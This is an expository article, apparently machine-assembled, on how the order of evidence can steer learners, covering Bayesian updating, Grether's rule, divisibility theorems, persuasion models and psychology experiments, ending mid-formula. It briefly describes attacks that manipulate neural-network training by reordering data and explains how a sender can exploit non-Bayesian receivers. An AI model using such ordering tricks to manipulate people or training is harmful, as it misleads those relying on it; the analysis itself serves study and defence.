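# Manipulating learners through the order in which they receive evidence

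## When should the order of evidence make no difference?

An *order effect* is a difference in a learner's final belief that comes only from the order in which the evidence arrives. *Order-only manipulation* is the deliberate use of order effects to steer a learner by rearranging a fixed set of evidence, without adding, dropping, repeating or altering any of it. A *learner* is anything that changes its beliefs or internal settings in response to evidence, such as a person, a mathematical rule for revising probabilities, a neural network in training or a language model reading a prompt.

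For *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information* (1998), Bergus, Chapman and colleagues sent 400 randomly selected family physicians a short written scenario about a young woman with painful urination, and 315 returned usable answers. Given only the complaint, the physicians put the probability of a urinary tract infection at about 67%. One group then read the history and physical examination, which pointed towards infection, followed by the laboratory results, which pointed away from it. The other group read the laboratory results first. Both groups ended with the same information, but those who read the laboratory results last put the probability of infection at 50.9%, while those who read the history and examination last put it at 59.1%. If order had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

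The eight-point difference is modest, but nothing about the patient accounts for it. According to the Overcoming Bias blog essay *Evidence Order Bias*, a very widely accepted principle of rationality is that beliefs should depend on the full set of one's evidence, not on the order in which one learned it.

### Why Bayesian updates add up

Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability that fixes how far a new fact should move confidence in a claim. It is easiest to read in terms of odds, meaning the probability of the claim divided by the probability of its negation, so that 75% corresponds to odds of 3. The new fact multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio: how probable the fact is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

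log-odds after both facts = log-odds before + log(ratio of fact 1) + log(ratio of fact 2)

The order of evidence should make no difference when each fact adds a fixed amount to a belief, because a sum is the same in any order. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, measures belief in doublings of the odds. A fact that is twice as likely if a claim is true as if it is false adds one unit of belief, however strong the belief was before.

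Suppose a claim starts at 50%, which is odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Signal A is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and signal B is the reverse. A adds log 3 to the log-odds and B subtracts the same amount. A learner who receives A first goes from 50% to 75% and back to 50%, while one who receives B first goes to 25% and back to 50%.

The rule guarantees that the two paths end at the same belief, but not that they match along the way. A learner who has to act after one signal acts at 75% or at 25%, depending on which signal someone put first. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) discusses the fact that a Bayesian's expected future belief always equals the present one. A learner at 75% therefore expects, on average, to stay at 75%, but whoever arranged the sequence knows that 50% comes next. Early stopping also makes order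 effects harder to measure. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), reordering the same clinical evidence changed 29.0–52.9% of language models' final outcomes, but that figure includes runs in which a model gave its diagnosis before it had seen all the evidence.

### Exchangeability

In the example, each signal had a fixed weight. The weight of an observation often depends on what came before it, but the final belief can still be independent of order. Metodiev and colleagues compare two hypotheses that can be illustrated with a coin. Either the coin is fair, or its chance of heads could be anything between 0 and 1, with all values equally probable. Both hypotheses start at 50%. Five heads in a row raise the probability of the second to 16/19, about 84%. A tail after that multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis by 2/7, lowering its probability to 32/53, about 60%.

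If the tail comes first instead, both hypotheses give it a probability of one half, so its ratio is 1 and it doesn't change the odds. The five heads after it have ratios of 2/3, 1, 6/5, 4/3 and 10/7, which bring the odds to 32/21, again a probability of 32/53. The tail changes the odds a lot in last place and not at all in first place, but the final belief is the same. So giving an item different weights in different positions does not prove that a learner is biased; the sign of bias is a different final belief when the same items are reordered.

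A series of observations is *exchangeable* for a learner who considers every ordering of the same results equally probable. Independent tosses of one coin are exchangeable, and so are marbles drawn from a bag without replacement. The marble draws are not independent, since drawing a red marble makes the next one less likely to be red, but red-then-blue is as probable as blue-then-red. *Meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses* (2019) explains that, under exchangeability, one can carry out Bayesian inference as a chain of successive updates, and the order of the data does not affect the result.

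Exchangeability matters when an observation's place in the sequence is all that distinguishes it. If every item has its own label, such as "the tail on toss six", the order in which a Bayesian hears the items doesn't affect their final belief, even if the items aren't exchangeable, because that belief depends on the whole set of labelled facts. For example, a Bayesian could read a set of old letters in any order and reach the same final belief, provided that each letter is dated.

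Engineers can design a system so that the order of evidence makes no difference. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes a memory for AI agents that consult outside sources. The memory stores its verified observations as two running sums and computes its estimates from those sums, so the order in which observations arrive cannot affect the estimates. Some learning rules other than Bayes' rule are also unaffected by order. *Divisible Updating* (Cripps, 2018) characterises the rules that give the same final belief whether a learner processes signals together or one after another, and some of these rules overreact or underreact to news.

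In *Commutativity or Holism?*, Weisberg argues that the principle conflicts with another attractive idea, that the import of an experience always depends on one's background assumptions. On his account, neither ordinary conditioning nor Jeffrey's rule, which extends it to uncertain evidence, can satisfy both. The principle's scope is also disputed. The Overcoming Bias essay gives academics as an example of irrational order dependence, since their views on key questions tend to follow where they went to graduate school. A reader replied that the principle applies to someone who has carefully considered both bodies of evidence, whereas hearing that other people hold another view is much weaker evidence than working through their reasons. The reply seems right, because most graduates have studied one school's material and only heard a summary of the rest. The example therefore mixes the effect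 of order with that of unequal evidence.

### When order is itself evidence

*Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) traces the order-independence of Bayesian updating to a special circumstance: neither experiment revises the information from the other or makes it obsolete. In a changing world that circumstance fails. Kolb and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, model a hidden state that flips at random between good and bad. If reliable evidence showed the state to be good some time ago, the probability that it is still good is

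p\* + (1 − p\*) · e^(−(λ₀ + λ₁) · age)

where λ₀ and λ₁ are the rates of switching out of the bad and the good state, and p\* is the long-run probability of the good one. If each state lasts ten days on average, day-old good evidence supports a belief of about 91%, and ten-day-old evidence only about 57%. Faced with one good report and one bad report, a learner should lean towards the later one.

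"Later" here refers to when the evidence originated, rather than when the receiver gets it. In Kolb and Zhou's model, a sender wants the receiver to believe in the good state and can delay disclosing evidence. When the evidence has a verifiable date, the sender gains nothing by withholding good news, because once the receiver sees the date, she believes what she would have believed had it been disclosed immediately. Without dates, if the receiver's initial belief is high enough relative to the sender's impatience, the sender withholds good evidence for a while so that it looks fresh. Gundogan and Bastopcu (2025), in *Timely Information for Strategic Persuasion*, likewise find that a sender can gain influence through the timeliness of information about a changing state, even when the receiver must find the messages worth following.

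The order in which facts arose can also matter because one of them may have shaped another. Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, analyse a hypothetical murder trial that closely follows a Californian case. The defendant says that he only witnessed the stabbing and that the killer was a huge Samoan man, in a city where Pacific Islanders make up about 1% of the population. According to a DNA report, an unidentified blood stain from the scene has a profile about 300 times likelier to come from a Samoan than from someone of another ethnic group. If the defendant spoke without knowing of the report, the probability of guilt in the model is 36%. If he knew of it first, the probability is over 90%, because a guilty man would have had a strong reason to invent that story. The exact figures depend on the researchers'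 own estimates of the underlying probabilities. Most of the other evidence, such as the victim's blood on the defendant's clothes, has the same weight whenever it came to light. A juror may hear the statement and the report in either order, as long as she learns which existed first.

The learner may also know that someone with an interest in the outcome chose the order of the evidence. The order is then further evidence, and its likelihood ratio compares how probable that order of those items is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. If the arranger knows nothing beyond the items themselves, the ratio is 1. A barrister who opens with his best exhibit reveals which exhibit he thinks is best, but this gives a juror who has seen every exhibit no further evidence about the claim. Halfway through the trial, the order does matter, because a juror who understands the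 tactic should expect the remaining exhibits to be weaker. If the arranger has private knowledge of the truth, the order can reveal some of it even after the last exhibit.

People seem to read meaning into order. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a Social Context*, reviews experiments by Krosnick, Li and Lehman in which participants received a general statistic and a description of an individual case. When the two conflicted, participants gave more weight to whichever came last. The effect largely disappeared when the experimenters told participants that the order was random. Schwarz attributes the effect to listeners expecting a cooperative speaker to save the important point for the end. If so, part of the effect is a sensible inference from a false premise, and the same may be true of part of the physicians' eight points. The learner is still not safe, because a manipulator can exploit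 the assumption of cooperation.

### Order, selection and falsification

The example with signals A and B also shows how order-only manipulation differs from selection and falsification. Bayes' rule protects only against reordering, which leaves a Bayesian at 50%. *Selection* changes which evidence the learner sees, or how often. If B is hidden and the learner does not suspect an omission, the belief ends at 75%. It also ends at 75% if the learner sees both signals but A is shown twice, as if the second showing were a new signal. *Falsification* changes the evidence itself. If a forger turns B into a second signal like A, the belief ends at 90%.

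It can be hard for a learner to tell that evidence has been selected. In the model in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), the receiver cannot verify whether the sender left data out. The sender can do nearly as well as possible by making a claim that may be exaggerated, then disclosing a large body of genuine data that looks as it would if the claim were true.

In practice, order-only manipulation and selection can be hard to separate. Reordering a fixed set of documents is order-only manipulation if the learner reads all of them, but it works as selection on a learner who stops after the first page. Research on neural networks sometimes puts both under one name. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks on training that leave every data point intact. Two of its methods only rearrange the examples, so each still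 appears once. One changes the sequence of whole groups of examples, and the other moves individual examples between groups. In the third method, called replacement, examples can repeat or never appear, which makes it a form of selection.

### Primacy and recency

An order effect is called a *primacy effect* if earlier information has more influence on the final belief, and a *recency effect* if later information does. The physicians showed recency. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* describes a common test in which participants watch a possible cause and its effect in two halves. The cause makes the effect more likely in one half and less likely in the other, so the average relation is zero. Participants who saw the positive half first and still judge the relation positive show primacy.

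Psychologists also use "primacy" and "recency" to describe memory. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, note that people remember the first and last items of a series better than those in the middle, and they distinguish this from order effects on decisions. Order can affect decisions for reasons other than memory. In the experiments that Schwarz reviews, recall tests made better memory for the last item an implausible explanation. Even when nobody is trying to manipulate the learner, someone has to choose an order, and experts may not agree on one. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would read a case file on alleged child abuse. Nineteen would start with the transcript of the child's interview, then watch the recording and end with the suspect's statement, while 16 would watch the recording before reading the transcript.

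### Learning by small steps

Neural network training lacks the built-in protection against order effects that Bayesian updating has. A network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. The *loss* measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The *gradient* of the loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, so a training step moves the parameters the opposite way. The *learning rate* scales the size of the step.

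Computing the gradient over millions of examples for every step would be slow. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) uses a small group of examples, a *batch*, for each update:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the batch's loss at the old parameters

One pass through the training set is an *epoch*. With 50,000 images and batches of 100, an epoch consists of 500 updates. Many training programs use *random reshuffling*, drawing a fresh random order of the examples for every epoch. Shumailov and colleagues explain that if every batch is equally likely to come next, the batch gradient on average equals the gradient over the whole set, though any single batch's gradient may be far off. They add that engineers rarely test or enforce this randomness.

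Order can matter because each update starts from the parameters the last one left, and the gradient depends on those parameters. Suppose a model has a single parameter, now at 0, and two training examples, one with a target of +1 and the other with a target of −1. The loss is half the squared distance from the target. At 0 the two gradients are equal and opposite, like signals A and B. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first example moves the parameter to 0.5. The parameter is now further from the second target, so the second gradient is larger and moves it to −0.25. In the reverse order it ends at +0.25. This difference is a simple example of the *order-dependent term*, the part of the parameter change over several steps that depends on the order of the batches. The difference shrinks quickly as the learning rate falls. At a learning rate of 0.01, the two end points are only 0.0002 apart.

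## Which ways of updating beliefs can be exploited through sequence?

In the small training example, order mattered because each step started where the previous one ended. Someone who revises an opinion one item at a time also starts from the belief the previous item left them with, and whether a manipulator can exploit this depends on how the person combines that belief with the new item. Economists and philosophers have described several departures from Bayes' rule precisely enough to work out which ones a manipulator can exploit, in which direction and by how much.

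### Grether's rule

A formula that goes back to the economist David Grether puts two weights into Bayes' rule:

new log-odds = α × old log-odds + β × log(likelihood ratio of the new evidence)

α sets how much weight the prior belief gets in an update, and β sets how strongly the learner reacts to the evidence. When both equal 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. The learner underreacts to the evidence if β is below 1 and overreacts if it is above 1. An α below 1 is *base-rate neglect*, which means giving the prior belief too little weight. The name comes from experiments in which people neglected base rates, such as the share of a city's taxis that are green. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) applies the idea to any prior belief, including one formed from earlier evidence.

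Suppose α = 0.8 and β = 1, and the learner receives the two opposed signals used earlier. A triples the odds of a claim, and B divides them by three. She starts at 50%, so her log-odds are 0. If B comes first, they fall to −1.10, a probability of 25%. When A arrives, she keeps 0.8 of that, or −0.88, and adds 1.10, ending at 0.22, a probability of about 55%. In the reverse order she ends at −0.22, or about 45%. This is a recency effect, so someone who wants her to believe the claim should present A last.

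An α above 1 has the opposite effect. With α = 1.2, a learner who sees A first reaches 1.10, inflates it to 1.32 when B arrives, and then subtracts 1.10. She ends at about 55% with the favourable signal first and about 45% with it last, which is primacy. For any two signals, the effect of swapping them is

log-odds with A last − log-odds with A first = β × (1 − α) × (log ratio of A − log ratio of B)

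The right-hand side is zero whenever α is 1, whatever the value of β, so misjudging the strength of evidence causes no order effect by itself. A learner with α = 1 and β = 0.5 goes from 50% to 63% on seeing A, where a Bayesian would go to 75%, but B brings her back to exactly 50%. When α isn't 1, β magnifies or shrinks the resulting order effect. The starting belief doesn't appear in the formula.

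In a longer sequence, each later update multiplies an earlier signal's weight by α. The last of n signals has weight β, the one before it αβ, the one before that α²β, and the original belief has weight αⁿ. If the learner neglects base rates, a manipulator does best to present the evidence in order from most unfavourable to most favourable. Suppose there are ten independent signals like A and ten like B, which leave a Bayesian at 50%. With α = 0.8 and β = 1, a learner ends at 98.8% if the ten favourable signals come last and at 1.2% if they come first. These weights produce a larger order effect than those Benjamin and colleagues report from experiments with repeated updating, where α averaged 0.88 and β 0.53. At those averages, reversing the order of two signals changes the final belief only from 48.3% to 51.7%, but with twenty signals the change would still be from 7% to 93% if the weights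 stayed constant throughout.

However much evidence such a learner has seen, the last few items can still move her substantially. If no signal is stronger than A, a learner with α = 0.8 and β = 1 can't hold odds above 243 to 1 for long, because at that level each update shrinks her existing odds by as much as the strongest favourable signal raises them.

Neglecting earlier conclusions is different from forgetting earlier evidence. Benjamin and colleagues illustrate this with a learner who interviews five employees to find out whether at least half of them agree with their manager's strategy. After each interview, she gives her previous conclusion too little weight. Yet when a third employee agrees, she becomes certain, because she remembers the first two who agreed and knows that three is more than half of five.

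The order effect also depends on her updating after each item. If she received A and B together, she would add their log ratios, get zero and stay at 50%. She would also end at 50% if she kept a list of all her evidence and recalculated from her original belief each time an item arrived. Benjamin and colleagues call this recalculation "pooling" and note that the two papers that tested it directly found evidence against people doing it.

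When α is below 1, even an irrelevant item can change a learner's belief. If α is 0.8, a learner who is 90% confident in a claim drops to about 85% after processing one. With β = 1, a fact that supports the claim also lowers her confidence if its likelihood ratio is below about 1.55, because neglecting the old belief then lowers her confidence more than the new fact raises it. Benjamin and colleagues apply this to a persuader who can choose whether to reveal a piece of evidence. If the audience already believes what he wants, he may hide even favourable evidence, because updating on it could weaken their belief. If their present belief is bad for him, he may reveal evidence against himself, because the act of updating weakens that belief. Both tactics are forms of selection. Someone who can only reorder the evidence can't use them, because a fixed number of items weakens the original belief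 equally in every order.

### Which rules are order-proof?

Within Grether's family, only the rules with α = 1 are unaffected by the order of evidence. For a much wider class of rules, Cripps proves that independence of order is equivalent to divisibility, which means that signals lead to the same belief whether they arrive together or one after another. The equivalence holds provided that the names of the signals don't affect the update.

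One direction of the proof is short. Suppose a test has three possible results. In one procedure, the learner first hears only whether the result was number 1 and, if it wasn't, then hears which of the other two it was. In the reversed procedure, she first hears whether it was number 2, number 3 or neither. This tells her the exact result, so the second stage adds nothing and she has in effect updated once. If reversing the stages makes no difference, then updating in two steps must give the same belief as updating in one.

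The main theorem adds three requirements to divisibility. Uninformative evidence must leave beliefs unchanged, relabelling the signals must not matter, and from at least one starting belief every new belief must be reachable through exactly one kind of evidence. Cripps shows that a rule meets all four requirements if and only if the learner converts her belief into a "shadow" belief with a fixed one-to-one function, applies Bayes' rule to the shadow belief, and converts the result back. The order of the evidence doesn't affect the result of Bayes' rule, so it doesn't affect her final belief either.

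The conversion can be strange. In one of Cripps's examples, the learner converts her probability to an angle, from 0 degrees at 0% to 90 degrees at 100%, and multiplies the angle's tangent by the square root of the likelihood ratio. At 50%, her angle is 45 degrees and its tangent is 1. Signal A raises the tangent to √3, which corresponds to 60 degrees and a belief of 66.7%. Signal B then returns her to 50%. If B comes first, her belief falls to 33.3% and then returns to 50%. Grether's rule with α = 1 is a simpler member of the class, in which the shadow log-odds are the ordinary log-odds divided by β.

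An updating rule can be immune to manipulation through order without being sensible. A learner who reads all evidence backwards, becoming more confident when she should become less so, satisfies the theorem, and Cripps calls her updating "bad Bayesian". A learner who never changes her mind fails the requirement that every belief be reachable, but her updating is still divisible, so the order of evidence cannot affect what she believes.

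Some reasonable-looking rules give different results depending on how the evidence is grouped or ordered. A *conservative Bayesian* works out the correct Bayesian answer but moves only part of the way towards it, for example halfway. Cripps describes such a person waiting at a bus stop and wondering whether the service is good. Suppose that she starts at 50%, always moves halfway, and that ten minutes without a bus are twice as likely under a bad service as under a good one. If she updates after ten minutes and again after twenty, her belief in a good service falls to about 34%. If she instead arrives after twenty minutes, hears that no bus has come and updates once, it falls to 35%. Order also has a small effect. With signals A and B, she ends at 50.9% if the favourable one comes last and 49.1% if it comes first.

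Cripps has a practical reason for wanting divisibility. A learner may intend to ignore uninformative evidence, such as a pair of equal and opposite signals taken together. If she processes the pair one signal at a time with a rule that isn't divisible, her belief may still move. A long enough series of such signals can move it a great deal, as the example with twenty signals showed. A rule can offer limited protection without being fully divisible. Cripps mentions one by Zhao under which the order of evidence doesn't matter, but only when the events are independent.

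In his 2018 draft, Cripps shows that Bayes' rule is the only order-proof rule under which the learner's expected future belief always equals her present one. The underreacting learner with α = 1 and β = 0.5 fails this second condition. Suppose she is at 80% and about to see either A or B, where A has a 75% chance of appearing if the claim is true and 25% if it is false. A would take her to 87.4% and B to 69.8%. She gives A a 65% chance, so her expected belief is 81.2%. She can therefore predict that she will become more confident on average, which no Bayesian can. The conservative Bayesian meets this condition but fails divisibility, so neither condition alone is enough to single out Bayes' rule.

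In a later draft, Cripps weakens the extra condition for cases with more than two hypotheses. The present belief need only be some weighted average of the possible new beliefs, provided that updating is also continuous and the learner recognises conclusive proof.

### Misreading contrary evidence

Grether's rule produces primacy when α is above 1, but people can also favour early evidence because it changes how they interpret later evidence. Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag modelled this in 1999 as *confirmatory bias*. In their model, as Benjamin and colleagues summarise it, people tend to misread new evidence as support for whichever of two hypotheses they currently think more likely. They don't know they are doing this, and they apply Bayes' rule correctly to what they think they saw.

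Suppose a learner has a 40% chance of misreading a signal that goes against her current leaning. She starts at 50%, sees A, reads it correctly and moves to 75%. Then B arrives. She has a 60% chance of reading it correctly and returning to 50%, and a 40% chance of mistaking it for another A and moving to 90%. Her final belief averages 66%. If B had come first, the average would be 34%.

An early signal can even outweigh a majority. Suppose the evidence is one A and two Bs, which would leave a Bayesian 25% confident in the claim. If a B comes first, this learner always ends up thinking the claim improbable. If A comes first, there is a 40% chance that she misreads the first B as an A. She then still favours the claim at the end, with 75% confidence if she reads the second B correctly and above 96% if she misreads it too. A manipulator who wants her to favour the claim can therefore raise his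 chance of success from zero to 40% just by putting A first.

A manipulator gains by presenting the best evidence first to a learner with confirmatory bias, who misreads what comes later, and last to a learner with base-rate neglect, who undervalues what came earlier. Mistaking one bias for the other therefore harms the manipulator's own case. Under base-rate neglect, an early signal loses influence with every later update, but under confirmatory bias it can have a permanent effect, because it determines how the learner reads the evidence that might have corrected it. Cripps counts the Rabin–Schrag model of confirmatory bias among those in which beliefs need not converge on the truth. His theorem does not apply to the model, because it covers rules that always give the same belief after the same evidence, and in the model what the learner perceives depends on chance.

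### When the evidence is itself uncertain

Bayes' rule in its basic form requires the learner to become certain of something, for instance that the laboratory result was negative. Experience is often less clear than that. Jeffrey conditionalization, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, deals with the case where an experience changes the probability of some proposition E without making it certain. If the experience leaves E with probability q, then the new probability of any other claim H is

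q × (old probability of H if E is true) + (1 − q) × (old probability of H if E is false)

Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that a piece of cloth is red, then glimpses it twice by candlelight. The first glimpse changes her confidence to 70%, and the second changes it to 40%. If the glimpses came in the reverse order, she would end at 70% instead. On a single question, the latest probability replaces the earlier ones, as it would under Grether's rule with α = 0. Some philosophers considered this a defect in the rule she follows.

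Marc Lange replied in 2000 that reversing the numbers does not reverse the experiences. The number that results from a glimpse depends partly on what the observer believed beforehand. A glimpse that lowers her confidence that the cloth is red from 70% to 40% must have been much stronger evidence against red than one that lowers it from 50% to 40%, so the two can't have been the same experience in different positions.

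Hartry Field and Carl Wagner helped to develop a reformulation in terms of *Bayes factors* that makes the reply precise. The Bayes factor of an experience is the odds after it divided by the odds before it. The first glimpse took the odds of red from 1 to 7/3, a factor of 7/3. The second took them from 7/3 to 2/3, a factor of 2/7. In the reverse order, the odds go from 1 to 2/7 (a probability of 22%) and then to 2/3 (40%). The observer ends at 40% either way because multiplying the factors, like adding log-odds, gives the same result in any order.

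Under the reformulation, if every glimpse has a fixed factor of 7/3, five similar glimpses in the same bad light raise the probability of red from 50% to nearly 99%, even though the later ones add little to the first. To avoid that, the observer has to let the factor depend on what she has already seen. More generally, a fixed factor doesn't reflect her opinion of the lighting or of her own eyesight. Weisberg identified this tension between making updates independent of order and letting background beliefs influence them.

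A manipulator can exploit the order of reports if the learner adopts each adviser's overall probability as her own, because she ends up with whatever probability the last adviser gave. He gains nothing from the order if she instead treats each report as evidence of a certain strength.

### What a persuader gains from timing

Economists use models of *persuasion* to study how much a manipulator gains from influencing what a learner does. In these models, a sender chooses which tests to run, and a receiver sees the results and then takes an action that affects them both. The sender cannot misreport the results, but he can design tests whose results are likely to suit him. If the receiver is Bayesian, the sender never gains by splitting the tests into several stages, since one combined test produces the same beliefs.

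Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, asks which other receivers this remains true for. In his model, the sender knows how the receiver updates and runs either one test or two in a row, choosing the second after seeing the first result. The receiver knows what each test could have shown, updates after each result and acts only at the end. Her updated belief may differ from the Bayesian posterior, but it must depend only on her prior and that posterior. This condition covers Grether's rule and the conservative Bayesian, but not a receiver who ignores correlations between signals.

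The theorem is that the receiver's updating is divisible exactly when the sender's best payoff is the same with one test as with two in every persuasion problem. It assumes that the receiver never rules out anything a Bayesian would still consider possible, that her belief varies smoothly with the Bayesian answer and with her prior, and that different Bayesian answers lead her to different beliefs. It also assumes that after conclusive proof her belief no longer depends on her prior. A conservative Bayesian violates this last assumption because she always keeps part of her old belief. For receivers like her, Kobayashi proves a second theorem, which covers senders who care only about the receiver's action. It implies that in at least one such problem the sender gains from a second test. Kobayashi reports that Yang and Yang (2026) reached a similar characterisation under different assumptions.

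A standard example shows the size of the gain. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% probable. Before seeing any evidence, both think it is 30% probable. The prosecutor's best test always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with some probability x. An incriminating result then has a likelihood ratio of 1/x, and he wants the largest x for which that result still raises the judge's probability of guilt to 50%.

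A Bayesian judge starts with odds of guilt of 3/7, so an incriminating result must have a likelihood ratio of at least 7/3 to bring the odds to even. This means x, the share of innocent defendants who get that result, can be as high as 3/7. The prosecutor then wins convictions against all of the 30% of defendants who are guilty and three sevenths of the 70% who are innocent, or 60% of defendants.

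If the judge follows Grether's rule with α = 0.5 and β = 1, she halves the log of the prior odds when she processes the result. This is the same as taking the square root of the odds, so she treats them as √(3/7), about 0.65, instead of 0.43. A likelihood ratio of 1.53 is now enough for her to convict, so x rises to 0.65 and the conviction probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.65, about 76%.

The prosecutor can do better by first presenting a test that reveals nothing. The judge still takes the square root of the odds, so her belief rises from 30% to about 40%. When the real test comes, she takes the square root again, which gives odds of 0.81. The likelihood ratio needed falls to 1.24, x rises to 0.81, and the prosecutor wins about 87% of cases.

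| Judge and procedure | Likelihood ratio needed | Innocent defendants convicted | All defendants convicted | Convicted defendants who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, one test | 2.33 | 43% | 60% | 50% |
| α = 0.5, one test | 1.53 | 65% | 76% | 40% |
| α = 0.5, empty test first | 1.24 | 81% | 87% | 35% |

In all three rows, the judge who convicts believes that guilt is 50% probable, but only the Bayesian judge is right. A second empty test would raise the conviction probability to 93%, and with enough empty tests the prosecutor could bring it arbitrarily close to 100%. Kobayashi regards such extreme outcomes as unnatural in some contexts and suggests limiting the number of steps or using a different updating rule.

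The gain comes from α alone. If the judge also underreacts to evidence, with α and β both at 0.5, one test gives the prosecutor a 60% conviction rate, the same as with a Bayesian. Running an empty test first still raises that to 76%. If the judge overweights her prior, with α above 1, an empty test moves her further from 50%, so the prosecutor does equally well with one test or two. The order of evidence can still affect her beliefs, since two opposed exhibits would leave her with different beliefs depending on which came first. A failure of divisibility implies only that timing matters in some persuasion problem, not that it matters in this one.

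Two features of the set-up make the prosecutor's task easier than it might be in a courtroom. One is that the judge considers only two possibilities. As Benjamin and colleagues point out, a long run of uninformative signals moves a learner with base-rate neglect towards equal probabilities for all the hypotheses she is considering. If the judge treated mistaken identity and self-defence as separate ways of being innocent, empty tests would move her towards a one-third probability of guilt, and they would never bring her to 50%.

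The other is that she updates on a test that could not have been informative. In the model of Benjamin and colleagues, a learner updates only on evidence that could have been informative, even if it turns out not to be. A prosecutor could get round this by using a test that is almost, but not entirely, worthless. Some experiments have found that people moderate their beliefs after worthless evidence and others haven't, though Benjamin and colleagues judge the findings supportive overall.

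The prosecutor in these models controls much more than order. He designs the tests, splits them into stages and adds empty ones, so his gains don't measure what reordering alone can achieve. But reordering alone can still change the verdict. Using the same numbers, suppose the file contains exactly two exhibits, an empty one and one with a likelihood ratio of 1.24, and he must show both to the judge with α = 0.5 and β = 1. If the empty exhibit comes first, she ends at 50% and convicts. If the informative exhibit comes first, the empty one then halves its effect, and she ends at about 47% and acquits.

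### Repeating evidence to a cautious receiver

In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das (2026) study when a sender gains from using several signals in particular kinds of persuasion problem. Their main example of a receiver is the conservative Bayesian, who never becomes certain of anything but gradually approaches the Bayesian answer if the sender keeps sending evidence that points to it.

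A prosecutor can gain by repeating evidence to a judge who moves only part of the way to the Bayesian answer. Suppose she always moves halfway, starts at 30%, and will convict only at 90%. Conclusive proof of guilt takes her to 65%, and no single exhibit can take her further. Showing her the same proof again takes her to 82.5%, and a third showing takes her to just over 91%, so she convicts. A Bayesian would learn nothing from the second and third showings. Under the definitions used here, repeating evidence counts as selection, not reordering.

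The sender can also try again after a failed test, because a conservative Bayesian never fully accepts the result. When the threshold for conviction is again 50%, a prosecutor with a single test needs a result that would take a Bayesian to 70%, which he can get in 42.9% of cases. In the remaining cases the test proves innocence, but the judge's belief in guilt falls only to 15%. The prosecutor can then use a second test that very rarely incriminates an innocent person. To convict, the judge now needs a result that would take a Bayesian from 15% to 85%, a likelihood ratio of about 32. The second test therefore succeeds about 3.1% of the times it is used and raises the overall probability of conviction from 42.9% to 44.6%, which is still lower than against a Bayesian.

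Azrieli and Das prove that gains of this sort arise in several standard settings. In one, the receiver has two actions and the sender always wants the same one. For receivers who never reach certainty and who learn from repetition, the sender gains in every such problem if and only if the receiver's prior belief is always a weighted average of her possible new beliefs. This condition, together with divisibility, helped to single out Bayes' rule. In another setting, the sender's payoff rises in proportion to the receiver's belief. He can't gain on average against a Bayesian there, since her expected belief never changes, but he can against a conservative Bayesian, because after the first signal he and the receiver disagree about how probable the next result is.

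The sender's power over this receiver still has limits, however long the sequence. Azrieli and Das contrast her with a receiver who treats correlated signals as independent. Levy and colleagues show that a sender with several signals can produce any distribution of beliefs he likes in that second kind of receiver, whatever the truth is.

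## When do people give more weight to early evidence, and when to late?

In the models, a learner who underweights her earlier conclusions gives more weight to late evidence (recency), while one who misreads later evidence to fit a first opinion gives more weight to early evidence (primacy). Experiments on people have found both effects, sometimes in tasks that look similar, and some experiments have found neither.

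### Asch's lists of adjectives

In the best-known example of primacy, Asch (1946, *Forming Impressions of Personality*) told 34 people that someone was intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, in that order, and asked them to describe him. Another 24 people heard the same list backwards. Most of the first group described an able person whose faults didn't overshadow his merits, while most of the second group described someone whose problems got in the way of his abilities.

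Asch thought that the first adjectives set the direction of a listener's impression, and that the listener then interpreted the later ones to fit. One participant, who had heard "intelligent" first, thought the man was stubborn because he knew what he was talking about. Another, who had heard "envious" first, thought he was probably maladjusted.

The effect varied from person to person. Asch read both versions to 24 new people, starting with the one that began with "envious", and 14 said their impression changed with the second reading. The other ten reported no change, and some said they had waited until the end of the list to form an impression. The result was weaker for a different pair of lists, in which the doubtful trait "evasive" came either first or last among six better ones. Some people who heard "evasive" last played it down or ignored it, while for others it overturned their whole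 impression.

Later work suggests that primacy with trait lists is real but small. Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, found it across five experiments with 2,882 participants. She also tested whether the effect arises because people assume that speakers mention the most important things first. She told some participants that a person had compiled the list and others that a computer had ordered it randomly, and found no evidence for this explanation. In the experiments Schwarz reviewed, by contrast, recency largely disappeared once people knew that the order was random.

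The entry *Forming impressions of personality* in FORRT's online record of replications lists one outright failure to replicate Asch's paper. That replication, *Forming Impressions of Personality* (2014), tested "primacy of warmth" rather than the effect of order. Primacy of warmth is the idea that judgments of warmth influence an impression more than judgments of competence do.

A more serious doubt is whether hearing adjectives read aloud resembles getting to know someone. *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) reports analyses, planned in advance, of how people judge actual behaviour. Overall impressions were more closely related to judgments of the person in later situations than in earlier ones. This may not be recency in the strict sense, because observers judging the later situations may also be drawing on the earlier ones.

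### The belief-adjustment model

In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn offered a model that predicts when each effect should appear. In their *belief-adjustment model*, a person holds a belief between 0 and 1 and moves it up or down as evidence arrives. Each item has a strength, also between 0 and 1. For judgments of whether a claim is true, the rule is

after favourable evidence: new belief = old belief + b × strength × (1 − old belief)

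after unfavourable evidence: new belief = old belief − a × strength × old belief

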